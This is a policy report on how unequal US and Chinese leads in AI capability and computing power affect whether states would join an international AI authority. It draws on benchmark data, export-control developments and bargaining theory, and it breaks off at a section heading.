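# Unequal national leads in advanced AI and the feasibility of an international authority

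## What is being asked, and what counts as a lead

Companies in the United States build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, companies in China come next, and every other country is further behind. Since at least 2023, researchers, companies and politicians have proposed an international authority with power to set, check or enforce limits on advanced AI, or to develop it jointly. Whether a state would accept such an authority depends partly on its place in this ranking. In this report, the leader is the state with the most capable AI, the follower is the next one, and third states are all the others.

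The leading state is best placed to found an international authority. It can reward others for joining with a share of technology they want, and if another member cheats, it has some time to react before that member catches up. But the leader also needs an authority least, because it may well win the race and so has a good outside option, meaning what a state expects to get without an agreement. A follower would gain a great deal from limits on the leader, but limits that stop both sides at once also keep the leader ahead, and a follower that signs may be giving up its chance of ever coming first.

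So the size of the lead ought to matter. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, which is about how such an agreement would end, Finke (2026) expects the signatories' incentives to depend sensitively on the gap between the leading state and the next. Finke argues that a wider gap would let the parties choose conditions for lifting the limits that track the real danger more closely, even if those conditions are harder to check and have less precedent. That holds only if the leading state is the one that cares most about the danger, which is an assumption about its politics as much as its technology.

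### What "six months ahead" can mean

A lead can be measured as a distance in capability, a length of time or a stock of machines, and these do not change together. Gan (2026) separates several of these measures in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's model of a pause in AI development. The capability gap is the distance between two states' best systems on some scale of ability. The calendar lag is how long ago the leader had the follower's present capability. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to match the leader if the leader stopped.

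The last two numbers can differ. Suppose the leader is 60 points ahead on some scale and both states advance by 10 points a month, so the calendar lag is six months. Then the leader stops. A follower that makes all its progress through its own research continues at 10 points a month and draws level in six months. Another follower starts with the same gap and speed, but gets only 2 of its 10 monthly points from its own research and 8 from diffusion, Gan's term for the spread of knowledge from the leader. In Gan's model, diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, so it adds fewer points as the gap narrows. This follower slows to 6 points a month at the halfway point and to little more than 2 near the end. It needs about twelve months to draw level, including more than five for the last quarter of the distance.

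The answer also depends on computing power. Gan considers a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from it. If the leader stops, that follower catches up in 4.4 months, because it has more capacity for research than the leader had when it covered the same ground. Three rivals could therefore all be "six months behind" while the leader could stop for twelve months before one of them caught up, but for less than five before another did. Gan took the twelve-month figure and the six-month lag from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the twelve-month figure is not a measurement of China. The model fits those two numbers only with a large share of diffusion.

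The real case at least shows how far the measures can diverge. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American company that makes the Claude models, put US systems "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones. It also cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce 4 percent as much computing power in 2026 as the American firm Nvidia. Anthropic's explanation for why the capability gap is not larger is that Chinese laboratories have talent, find ways around export controls, and practise distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has an interest in this account, because it competes with these laboratories and wants tighter controls. The causes it names would have different effects if the leader stopped. The follower would gain less from distillation as it caught up, but it could keep using chips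 obtained through loopholes for its own research.

### A ladder of authorities

How much a lead matters also depends on what the authority would require of its members. Proposals range from a telephone line to a world monopoly, and a state that would gladly accept the first may never consider the second.

The most limited option is an incident channel, a line on which governments can warn each other when something goes wrong. The United States and China agreed to set one up in September 2026, and Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported statements from both governments confirming it. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, it is unclear what would count as an incident and what each side would have to tell the other. Such a channel limits nobody and is hardly an authority, which is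 probably a good part of why the two powers could agree on it.

A state that joins a standards body gives up some freedom over its own regulation. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions and leave each state's regulator to oversee its companies. The leading state could then keep outsiders away from its laboratories' secrets. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states specialised chips. These measures would penalise a third state that needs foreign markets and hardware, but it is much less obvious how they would work against the country whose companies design the chips. The proposal does not cover military AI.

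An inspectorate would also require states to give up secrecy. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities and refers violations to the UN Security Council, which decides whether to act. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) included monitoring compliance among the tasks an international body might take on. However, they expected adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult, and they left open how to get states to take part.

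Some proposals would set different obligations for different states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) pairs an inspectorate with a counterpart of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states renounce nuclear weapons while a few keep them. Arrangements of this kind, in which the strongest states give up the least, have the best historical support. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) found that non-proliferation combined with norms about use was the only multilateral arrangement for powerful military technology with a strong precedent. They found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of such a technology when it had no ready substitute.

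Joint enforcement goes against that record. Under it, several states together detect and stop violations, including those by the strongest member. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would begin with the United States and China on an Executive Council and would support each in independently checking the other's compliance. The council could admit more states, but the drafters want few parties so that it can act quickly, which leaves most third states with little say.

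Joint enforcement does not strictly need a central body. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposal for a US–China deal, has no single global regulator. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country would regulate its own companies, and all the others could verify what it was doing. If the deal broke down, the parties would destroy the computing power built since it began, either by using switches controlled by the rival or by striking data centres that each side had deliberately built in third countries. Whatever the institutional form, the leader has to put something valuable within reach of other states. If it joins a council without doing this, it has agreed to inspection but not to joint enforcement.

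A joint monopoly, in which one international body develops the most advanced AI and no state does so alone, is at the top of the ladder. Many scholars and policymakers preferred this solution in the early nuclear era, and the American Baruch Plan of 1946 proposed something like it for atomic energy. Emery-Xu and his co-authors think it deserves another look. States would give up more sovereignty but face less invasive monitoring, presumably because inspectors would only have to establish whether a national programme exists, not whether it stays within agreed limits. The ladder therefore ranks authorities by how much power states hand over, and a higher rung does not always mean more inspectors. A joint project is also not always a joint monopoly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also recommends an American-led partnership of allies, on the grounds that the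 allies would have a clear lead over everyone outside.

### Signing, complying and lasting

People who call an international authority "feasible" or "unrealistic" may be talking about whether states would sign, whether they would then comply, or whether the arrangement would survive a change in which states are ahead. A lead can make one of these more likely and another less likely.

A state decides whether to sign by comparing the agreement with what it would face outside it, and other states can change that alternative. Trager and his co-authors suggest that a small group might start first. A state that then refused the wider agreement would be outside a group that already controlled part of the market, rather than in a world without rules. The threat of exclusion works best on third states, because a leader with a large home market and its own chips has less to fear from it.

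Compliance concerns breakout, which is a secret or open advance by a state that had agreed to hold back. Verification, through inspectors, chip counts and data centre audits, lets other states detect a breakout, but it has to do so in time. If a follower needs eight months to catch up, an inspector who discovers its secret programme in the tenth month is too late. A longer catch-up time therefore gives inspectors more time to act. Gan finds that the hardest case is two states with exactly the same capability, because any secret advance immediately puts the cheating state ahead. Monitoring cannot deter a breakout unless the cheating state needs a sizeable lead before its advantage becomes decisive.

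More monitoring can discourage states from signing. In Gan's model, a state joins only if verification costs it less than it gains from cooperating, and the model counts only money and other resources as costs. Inspections may also expose military or commercial secrets, a risk that Gan leaves out and that could well matter more to a leading state. Unless verification leads to action, there is little to make a great power keep its word. Finke assumes an agreement in which no signatory can switch off another's data centres, and concludes that states would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

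An arrangement can also fail even if everyone complies. Finke gives the example of a country outside the agreement that starts far behind and then acquires enough chips to put it on roughly equal footing with the leading members. Finke recommends letting members withdraw at four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long and members would want time to stay ahead. International law also sometimes allows a country to leave a treaty after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances, and Finke thinks a newcomer with a realistic chance of overtaking the members would probably qualify. Gan describes a less visible change. If both sides stop improving their systems but keep installing chips, the capability gap stays the same but the catch-up time shrinks, which leaves the leader less protected against a breakout.

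The main positions on leads differ partly because they concern different stages of this process. Anthropic holds that the prospects for engaging China on safety are best when the United States has a large lead in capability, and believes a lead of 12 to 24 months is within reach. Others hold that only near-equals can strike a fair bargain, since a state well ahead has no reason to offer one. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) came close to this view when they said that Washington had asked for talks out of fear that China was gaining the upper hand. Another view is that the lead matters less than the danger both countries share. *Total research transparency would be nice*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, presents Plan A this way, as an arms control deal that gives both countries time to make their systems safe without fearing that the other will race ahead. Xiao (2026), writing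 from Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues more modestly for practical cooperation alongside competition in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

Anthropic's argument is about whether the follower will negotiate. It does not address the harder question for joint enforcement, which is whether a leader with a two-year advantage would then accept an authority able to stop an American laboratory.

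No government has yet had to decide whether to join an AI authority with powers of enforcement, so the evidence is indirect. Measurements can show how large the leads are, but not what states would do about them. Bargaining theory and formal models give exact conditions for a deal to hold, but these depend on payoffs the modeller chose, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values the model places on survival and strategic control. The history of atomic weapons and unequal treaties records real decisions, but about technologies that were easier to count and slower to change. Experiments and surveys test how people respond to being ahead or behind, usually with far less at stake. The closest evidence is how governments and laboratories have acted since 2025, but so far it mostly concerns the lower rungs. Draft agreements show what their drafters expect a leader and a follower to demand,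 but no leader or follower has yet confirmed those expectations.

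## How large the national leads are in late 2026

The United States is months ahead of China in the capability of its released AI models, and years ahead in computing power. The estimated lead in models depends on the test and even on the day of measurement, so two governments could enter a negotiation with quite different ideas of what each has to lose.

### The lead in capability

The longest record comes from Epoch AI, a research group that merges many benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of this index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

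Most newer estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters for anyone to download, while the developer of a closed model controls who can use it and how. The best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the gap between them roughly measures the national gap. The measure is rough because Chinese companies also sell closed models, and one of those could be better than their best open model.

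On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the first publicly available closed model to match its score, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had done so 93 days earlier. The same calculation gave 64 days on November 4, when Moonshot released the weights. Neither model had changed in between, but the measured lag grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release, so officials could report either two or three months from the same data. Raschka also found that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so the American lead belongs to a few companies that keep their weights private.

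Other general measures give slightly longer lags. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of task that models can complete and found a lag of 4.4 months. Closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models could.

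The gap is wider in cybersecurity, which an authority would probably care about more than average ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested slightly older Chinese models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had claimed a lag of six to twelve months for the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Moonshot released its much stronger Kimi K3 model ten weeks later, as Axios noted in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

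Public benchmarks may understate how far followers lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months where the test questions were public, but by eight to ten months where they were private. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not. Observers disagreed about Kimi K3 for similar reasons. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimated that the model had cut the gap from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought it was at least four months behind and more likely six, because it probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use.

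Nearly the same situation can also be described as parity if the lead is measured as a percentage of a test score, which indicates little about time. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index had found a difference of only 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models. In Raschka's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored about 8 percent below the leading closed model, which had taken about three months to improve by that much.

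A shorter lag in months does not necessarily mean that China is catching up in capability. In Epoch AI's data, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored about 9 points below Google's Gemini 3 Pro and slightly below OpenAI's o3, which had come out seven and a half months earlier. In early 2026, an average gap of 8 points corresponded to only four months. The comparison is rough because the scores have margins of error of several points, but it suggests that part of the apparent catching up is due to faster progress at the frontier. Mowshowitz likewise argues that Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, but that each month now contained more progress.

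### The lead in computing power

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its computing capacity by counting the cooling units on each building in satellite images, working out how much electrical power those units could support, and using Huawei's sales to judge which chips were inside. They put the capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s (90 percent confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000). The H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, is the usual unit for measuring AI computing capacity. The estimate is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and even the top of the range is only about an eighth. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Horinger.

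According to Epoch AI, the largest American site had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s in August 2024, two years before China's Horinger site reached that size. The record size has since doubled every seven months, while Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will take until early 2028 to grow by three quarters.

One pair of sites may not represent two countries, and national estimates vary. Wang (2026), in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimates that the United States has seven times China's computing capacity, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates nine times. The ratio for new production is much larger. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, each with about a seventh of the performance, for roughly 1/25 of Nvidia's total computing power.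 They think Huawei will stay around four years behind until 2030. In testimony to Congress in June 2026, David Feith cited a lower estimate of Huawei's output, 1 to 2 percent of American production. If China had to rely on Huawei alone, its share of the world's computing power would shrink.

Huawei cannot easily close this gap by spending more. American export controls keep its manufacturing partner from getting the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in memory supply to fall from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, by which time the performance of each chip will start to become the tighter limit. China has plenty of electricity, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast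 expansion of power supply that could narrow the gap. Cheap power makes inefficient chips more practical to use, but it does not increase the supply of chips.

### How a small gap survives beside a large one

China has much less hardware, but it has not fallen further behind each year. One reason is that the gap between individual laboratories is smaller than the gap between the national totals. American computing power is spread over several competing companies, and Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Extra chips also bring diminishing returns, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the computing power makes research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to a square-root relationship.

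But 1.9 times is still a large difference, and it should have widened the gap unless Chinese laboratories were getting help. If Parrack's figure is right and the capability gap has been roughly steady, a little over half of Chinese progress comes from the laboratories' own research and the rest from diffusion. The channels of diffusion include published methods and distillation. Mowshowitz thinks Kimi K3 was partly a product of distillation, while Interconnects puts more weight on Moonshot's skill in scaling up known techniques. Chinese engineers have also made their models more efficient. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan described designs that activate only part of a model for each piece of text, and a DeepSeek method, adopted by other Chinese laboratories, for reducing memory use.

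Chinese companies also use many foreign chips. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying the South China Morning Post, put the capacity they would rent from foreign data centres in 2026 at the equivalent of a million H100s, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times Horinger's capacity and more than the combined power of all the Ascend 910C chips, the main type at Horinger, that Huawei had sold by March 2026. Satellite images of Inner Mongolia therefore miss much of the computing power that Chinese laboratories use.

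The shortage is most visible when a company has to serve customers. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of capacity. A follower can thus have a model almost as good as the leader's but be able to run far fewer copies of it. Parrack considers this the real American advantage. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could use about nine times as much AI in its economy and armed forces.

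In November 2026 Washington and the American laboratories moved against several of these channels at once. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) lists smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and the outputs of American models. The new rule on rented chips took effect on November 19. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (law firm Morrison Foerster, November 2026). *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to as much as nine months.

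That forecast depends on enforcement in many countries, but the mechanism is plausible. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot would expect to take a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now, if it lost all access to rented chips. A company that released a model two months behind the leader and then waited a year would be fourteen months behind just before its next release, although other Chinese companies might release models in the meantime.

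Chinese companies have few places to move this work. Tang and Tran wrote in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (February 2026) that an American decision to sell China H200 chips, which are more powerful relatives of the H100, would ease China's chip shortage in the short term. But Tom's Hardware reported that regulators let Chinese buyers use H200s only inside China, while Beijing told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations. Beijing was therefore steering companies towards the same foreign capacity that the November rule now restricts. The two American decisions also show that the lead in computing power depends heavily on policy. Washington widened the lead in November and could offer to narrow it again as part of a bargain.

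### Third states

No third state is close to China in both models and chips. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. China, every other American company and all third states shared the rest. Third states can therefore usually bring something other than a competing model to a bargain, and some of the most influential third states would rank near the bottom by capability.

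The states with the most leverage are those that control a step in making chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, South Korean firms make most of the high-bandwidth memory, and Japan supplies essential materials and equipment. None of these countries has a leading model, but American controls on China would have large gaps without their cooperation. An international authority would need the same cooperation to track or limit chips. In principle, these countries could slow the United States as well as China, but they all rely on the United States for security and would find it very hard to use that power against it.

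Britain and the European Union come next. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Epoch AI lists its Gemini models as both American and British. A British government body has tested the cyber abilities of leading models since 2023, and an international inspectorate would need that kind of expertise. The EU has a large market and regulates foreign developers that sell there, but its models are further behind. In Epoch AI's data, Mistral Medium 3, a French model from May 2025, scored well below a DeepSeek model from the same month and about as high as an Anthropic model from October 2024. European governments can still train their own models. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that built one on public supercomputers and released everything, including the training data.

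The Gulf states have capital, energy and room for data centres, but they need American chips to fill them. In *AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"*, Fedasiuk (2026) wants the United States to export computing power to other countries while withholding it from China. Under that policy, the Gulf states would have a good deal to lose by defying Washington. They could also be useful hosts for the data centres that the United States and China would build in third countries under Plan A.

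India has a very large market and many engineers, but little of the hardware. Its main contribution would probably be legitimacy, since an authority without India would seem to represent only rich countries and China. Smaller states where Chinese companies rent chips may have something more specific to offer, since they could require the providers they host to keep records of their customers, which an inspectorate would want to see. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses computing power unless providers identify their customers.

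### What outsiders cannot see

All the capability figures come from released models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The leader certainly has stronger models than the public can use. OpenAI cancelled a release over safety concerns in September 2026, as Parrack recounts. In December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*). Chinese companies may be holding models back too. If both sides wait equally long before a release, the true lead is the same as the public one. Otherwise the two leads differ by the difference between the delays, which no outsider knows.

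The chip counts have a similar weakness, because sales records miss smuggled chips and the H100-equivalent unit reflects only peak calculating speed, not memory or the connections between chips. None of the measures covers military use either, and a state with the second-best model might still be first to build AI into its forces. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* makes a related argument that, in civilian technology, government priorities and a shortage of resources have pushed Chinese developers to compete on things other than the most capable model.

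It is even harder to say how fast the lead could grow. As AI systems do more of the research on their successors, computing power turns more directly into progress, which should favour the leader. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories may also gain an advantage by training their models continuously on user feedback. However, Parrack warns that a state could erase most or all of the American lead overnight by stealing a model's weights, and that the laboratories are not on course to secure themselves against a foreign government. The United States has been first since 2023, but its lead in capability is less secure than its lead in computing power, because a thief can copy a model but not a data centre.

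A Chinese negotiator could therefore point to the 64-day gap at Kimi K3.1 Pro's release and believe that the American lead in capability is about two months. An American negotiator could point to private benchmarks, cybersecurity and unreleased models and believe that the lead is nine months, or perhaps a year. They would disagree less about computing power, where the United States has at least seven times as much as China and is two to four years ahead.

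Catch-up time, meaning how long a follower would need to draw level after the leader stopped, matters more for enforcement, but nobody has measured it. Gan's model gives a rough idea. A follower that makes slightly over half of its progress through its own research, as Parrack's figure implies for China, would need about 1.35 times its calendar lag to catch up. A two-month lag would then protect the leader for less than three months, and a nine-month lag for about a year. If the leader could also stop all diffusion, a nine-month lag would protect it for about seventeen months. If someone stole the weights of the leader's best model, the leader might have almost no time.

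## Bargaining theory: what each state compares before it joins

A state joins an authority if its share of the benefits, minus the drawbacks of membership, is worth at least as much as its outside option, meaning what it would get by staying out. The drawbacks include payments, lost freedom and whatever inspectors might learn.

Fearon (1995) worked out this logic for war in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Two players have $100 to divide. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them, so both do better with any split that leaves each more than $30. Such splits exist whenever fighting is costly, provided that the players agree on the odds, do not like gambling for its own sake and can divide the prize finely enough.

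The same arithmetic applies to a race for the most powerful AI. Suppose the technology is worth 100 points and the winner takes all of it. Each state loses 20 points to spending and accidents if it races, or 5 points if it joins an authority. Two evenly matched states each have a 50 percent chance of winning, while a state with a large lead has a 75 percent chance.

| | Parity | Large lead |
|---|---|---|
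| Leader's outside option | 30 | 55 |
| Follower's outside option | 30 | 5 |
| Smallest share the leader accepts | 35 | 60 |
| Smallest share the follower accepts | 35 | 10 |
| Leader's share in an acceptable deal | 35 to 65 | 60 to 90 |

A deal is possible in both cases, and the range of acceptable shares is 30 points wide in each. That is the 40 points the two states save by not racing minus the 10 points they give up for membership. Neither number depends on the lead, so a larger lead moves the range in the leader's favour without changing its width.

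That is a problem for an authority, because its rules may fix the shares in advance. Equal votes and equal limits on computing power would suit two states at parity. With a large lead, an equal split leaves the leader 10 points short, so the follower would owe it a side payment of at least 10, perhaps by opening its market. The follower could give up to 40 without being worse off than if it stayed out. If the rules favour the leader, the payment goes the other way. A rival with an even chance of winning would refuse a freeze that gave the other state 80 of the 100 points, unless it received at least 15 in money, technology or access.

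A state's decision to join depends on the size of the winner's advantage as well as the odds of winning. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that even artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most valuable tasks) would not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons or block a nuclear attack. The loser of the race would then still be hard to coerce. Suppose that losing is worth 30 points instead of nothing, and winning 70 instead of 100. A leader with a 75 percent chance of winning now needs only 45 points to join, so it would accept an equal split without any payment.

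The range disappears if membership costs each state more than the 20 points it saves by not racing, or if the two governments disagree enough about the odds. A leader that puts its chance of winning at 90 percent demands 75 points, and a follower that thinks the race is even demands 35, for a total of 110, which is more than there is to divide. Fearon adds that governments cannot resolve such a disagreement just by talking, because each gets better terms by exaggerating its strength. The American and Chinese governments could easily be in this position, since the strongest evidence about the lead is in models that the laboratories have not released.

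Fearon doubts that many prizes are truly indivisible, since states can add money or concessions on other issues. This could apply to being first in advanced AI, which might seem impossible to share. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that even if only one side can have the prize, both would prefer a lottery with the same odds as the fight and none of the damage, but the loser of the lottery could still start the fight.

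### Why a growing lead makes promises hard to believe

In a commitment problem, a bargain fails because a party that will be stronger later cannot bind itself now. Fearon explained preventive war this way, and Powell found the same mechanism in several other kinds of conflict. Suppose a follower could attack the leader's AI programme today with a 40 percent chance of winning, and the conflict would destroy a fifth of everything at stake. Attacking is then worth 32 percent of the total to the follower, which is 40 percent of the remaining four-fifths.

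Suppose that the leader's chance of prevailing will soon rise to 90 percent. The leader will then be able to take 72 percent by force and will not settle for less, so the follower can expect at most 28 percent from a peaceful settlement. A patient follower attacks now, even though war would destroy a fifth of the value. The leader would promise more than 28 percent to prevent the attack, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. If the leader's chance were to rise only to 80 percent, the follower could expect up to 36 percent from peace and would wait.

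In general, bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the parties save by not fighting. For patient states in this example, the condition is Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in the leader's chance of winning and d is the fraction that conflict destroys. If conflict destroys a fifth, a shift of more than 25 percentage points leads to an attack. If it destroys half or more, no shift is large enough to cause one.

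A war between nuclear powers would probably destroy far more than half of the value at stake, so a follower would probably tolerate a large shift in power before attacking. Sabotage would destroy much less. If it destroyed only 5 percent of the value, a shift of little more than 5 percentage points would justify it. However, in Powell's model an attack settles the contest for good, while sabotage would more likely only delay it.

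People disagree about how far this applies to AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses Fearon's theory to argue that pre-emptive war is a significant risk before one state develops superintelligence. In that theory, the declining state fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime, even if it does not expect an attack. German leaders in 1914, for example, feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. If Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, those terms would be less harsh for a nuclear-armed follower. But Karl Mueller points out in another chapter of the volume edited for RAND and Perry World House that governments act on what they believe. A follower that wrongly expected the leader to neutralise its deterrent might still attack.

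The speed of a change in power matters more than its total size. Powell considers states bargaining over a source of power, such as strategic territory, and computing power is similar. The weaker state gives way step by step without fighting if each concession strengthens the other side only slightly, but patient states fight over a concession that would cause a sudden jump in power. A threshold beyond which AI rapidly improves itself would therefore be more dangerous to an agreement than the same progress spread over a decade.

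An agreement can also fail when the lead is stable, if the first state to break out gains enough. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but would each shoot the other in the back if given the chance. Suppose that two equal states each have a 70 percent chance of winning the AI race if they break out first and a 30 percent chance if they are second. Each then needs 55 of the 100 available points to stay in the agreement, so no division can satisfy both. Timely verification can solve this problem, but repeated dealings cannot, because a state that loses everything has no later round in which to retaliate.

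Whether the lead is stable, growing or shrinking also affects when states want to sign. A stable lead gives neither side a reason to wait for better odds. If the lead is growing, the leader can expect better terms later, and the follower would like to settle early but has to doubt the leader's promises. If the lead is shrinking, their positions are reversed. A leader that expects to be overtaken would like to lock in terms while it is still ahead, and the follower has reason to hold out.

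States have long used arms control to lock in an advantage. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) lists advantage, disarmament and stability among its main aims, and finds all three in the Nixon administration's negotiation of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. A leader in AI might likewise propose a cap on whatever the follower is increasing fastest, and the follower would probably see that the cap favours the leader.

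An agreement is least likely when the leader expects its lead to grow and the follower expects to catch up, since both would rather wait. The current evidence allows both expectations, because the American lead is much larger in chips than in models. Both states would want to negotiate soon if the leader feared losing its place and the follower feared falling too far behind to catch up.

One remedy is for the rising state to give up some of the source of its new strength. Under the old European practice of compensation, a state that gained territory was expected to allow its rivals comparable gains. Fearon reads this as such a remedy, because it reduced the rivals' reason to attack. The AI Futures Project's idea of building data centres where the rival could destroy them similarly makes the leader's restraint less dependent on its future goodwill.

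### Whether an authority needs a dominant power

So far, a large lead has mainly made equal terms harder to reach, but an older school of thought holds that international institutions depend on a dominant power. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States would not. On this view, a dominant state gains so much from order that it will maintain it even if others contribute little.

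Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, explains why such a state might also accept limits on itself. The winner of a great war can dominate the other states, abandon them, or bind itself and them in institutions. If it binds itself, it eases their fear of domination and abandonment and gets a favourable order that may outlast its supremacy. Ikenberry argues that a larger gap in power helps, because the leader has more to offer for long-term agreements and the weaker states have more reason to want it restrained. After 1945 the United States helped found the United Nations, the Bretton Woods institutions for the world economy, and NATO. *Crisis of the Old Order*, from a later Ikenberry book, describes the bargain behind that order, in which the United States supplied security and open markets.

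This conflicts less with the bargaining example than it seems to, because a strong leader can found an institution on terms that suit it. Ikenberry says that the United States tried to lock other states in while keeping itself as free as possible. His argument also depends on conditions that do not hold for AI. A war had just destroyed the old order, and many of the states involved were democracies, which Ikenberry thinks can bind themselves more credibly. Most importantly, the weaker states had little prospect of overtaking the United States within a year. Ikenberry recognises that states might do better to wait if they expect the dominant power to decline.

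Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that cooperation can continue after a dominant power declines. Institutions give states information about one another and make new agreements easier to reach, so a group of states may find them worth maintaining without one state in charge. This is encouraging for an authority among states at parity in AI, but Keohane's main cases were trade, money and oil, where a state hurt by cheating can usually retaliate later. His argument is less encouraging if a single successful breakout could settle the contest.

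Lloyd Gruber argues in *Ruling the World* (2000) that states may join an institution only because a powerful group has made it worse to stay outside. In Gruber's account, Mexico sought a trade agreement with the United States partly because the earlier agreement between the United States and Canada had worsened its position. Suppose a third state gets 20 points outside any authority and would get 10, after costs, inside one, so it refuses to join. If the major powers then form an authority that restricts the state's access to chips, and its payoff outside falls to 5, it joins but is still worse off than before. A long list of members would therefore be weak evidence that third states benefit.

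States may also compare their gains with those of their rivals. Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that a state may refuse a profitable deal if its partner profits more, because the partner could later use the difference against it. Grieco wrote a state's payoff as V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much it worries about the difference. In the large-lead example, suppose a deal gives the leader 65 points and the follower 35. After membership costs, the leader is 5 points better off than if it raced, and the follower is 25 points better off. The leader refuses if k is above 0.25. As k rises, the range of acceptable deals shrinks towards the 75–25 split in the leader's favour, where both gain equally.

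Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that concerns about relative gains weaken quickly as the number of states grows, since a state that gains a little less than one partner may gain more than several others. This helps explain why states other than the United States and China might join a broad authority without worrying much about who benefits most. The argument applies much less to those two, because neither has another rival close enough to make the gap between them matter less.

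### What inspectors would learn

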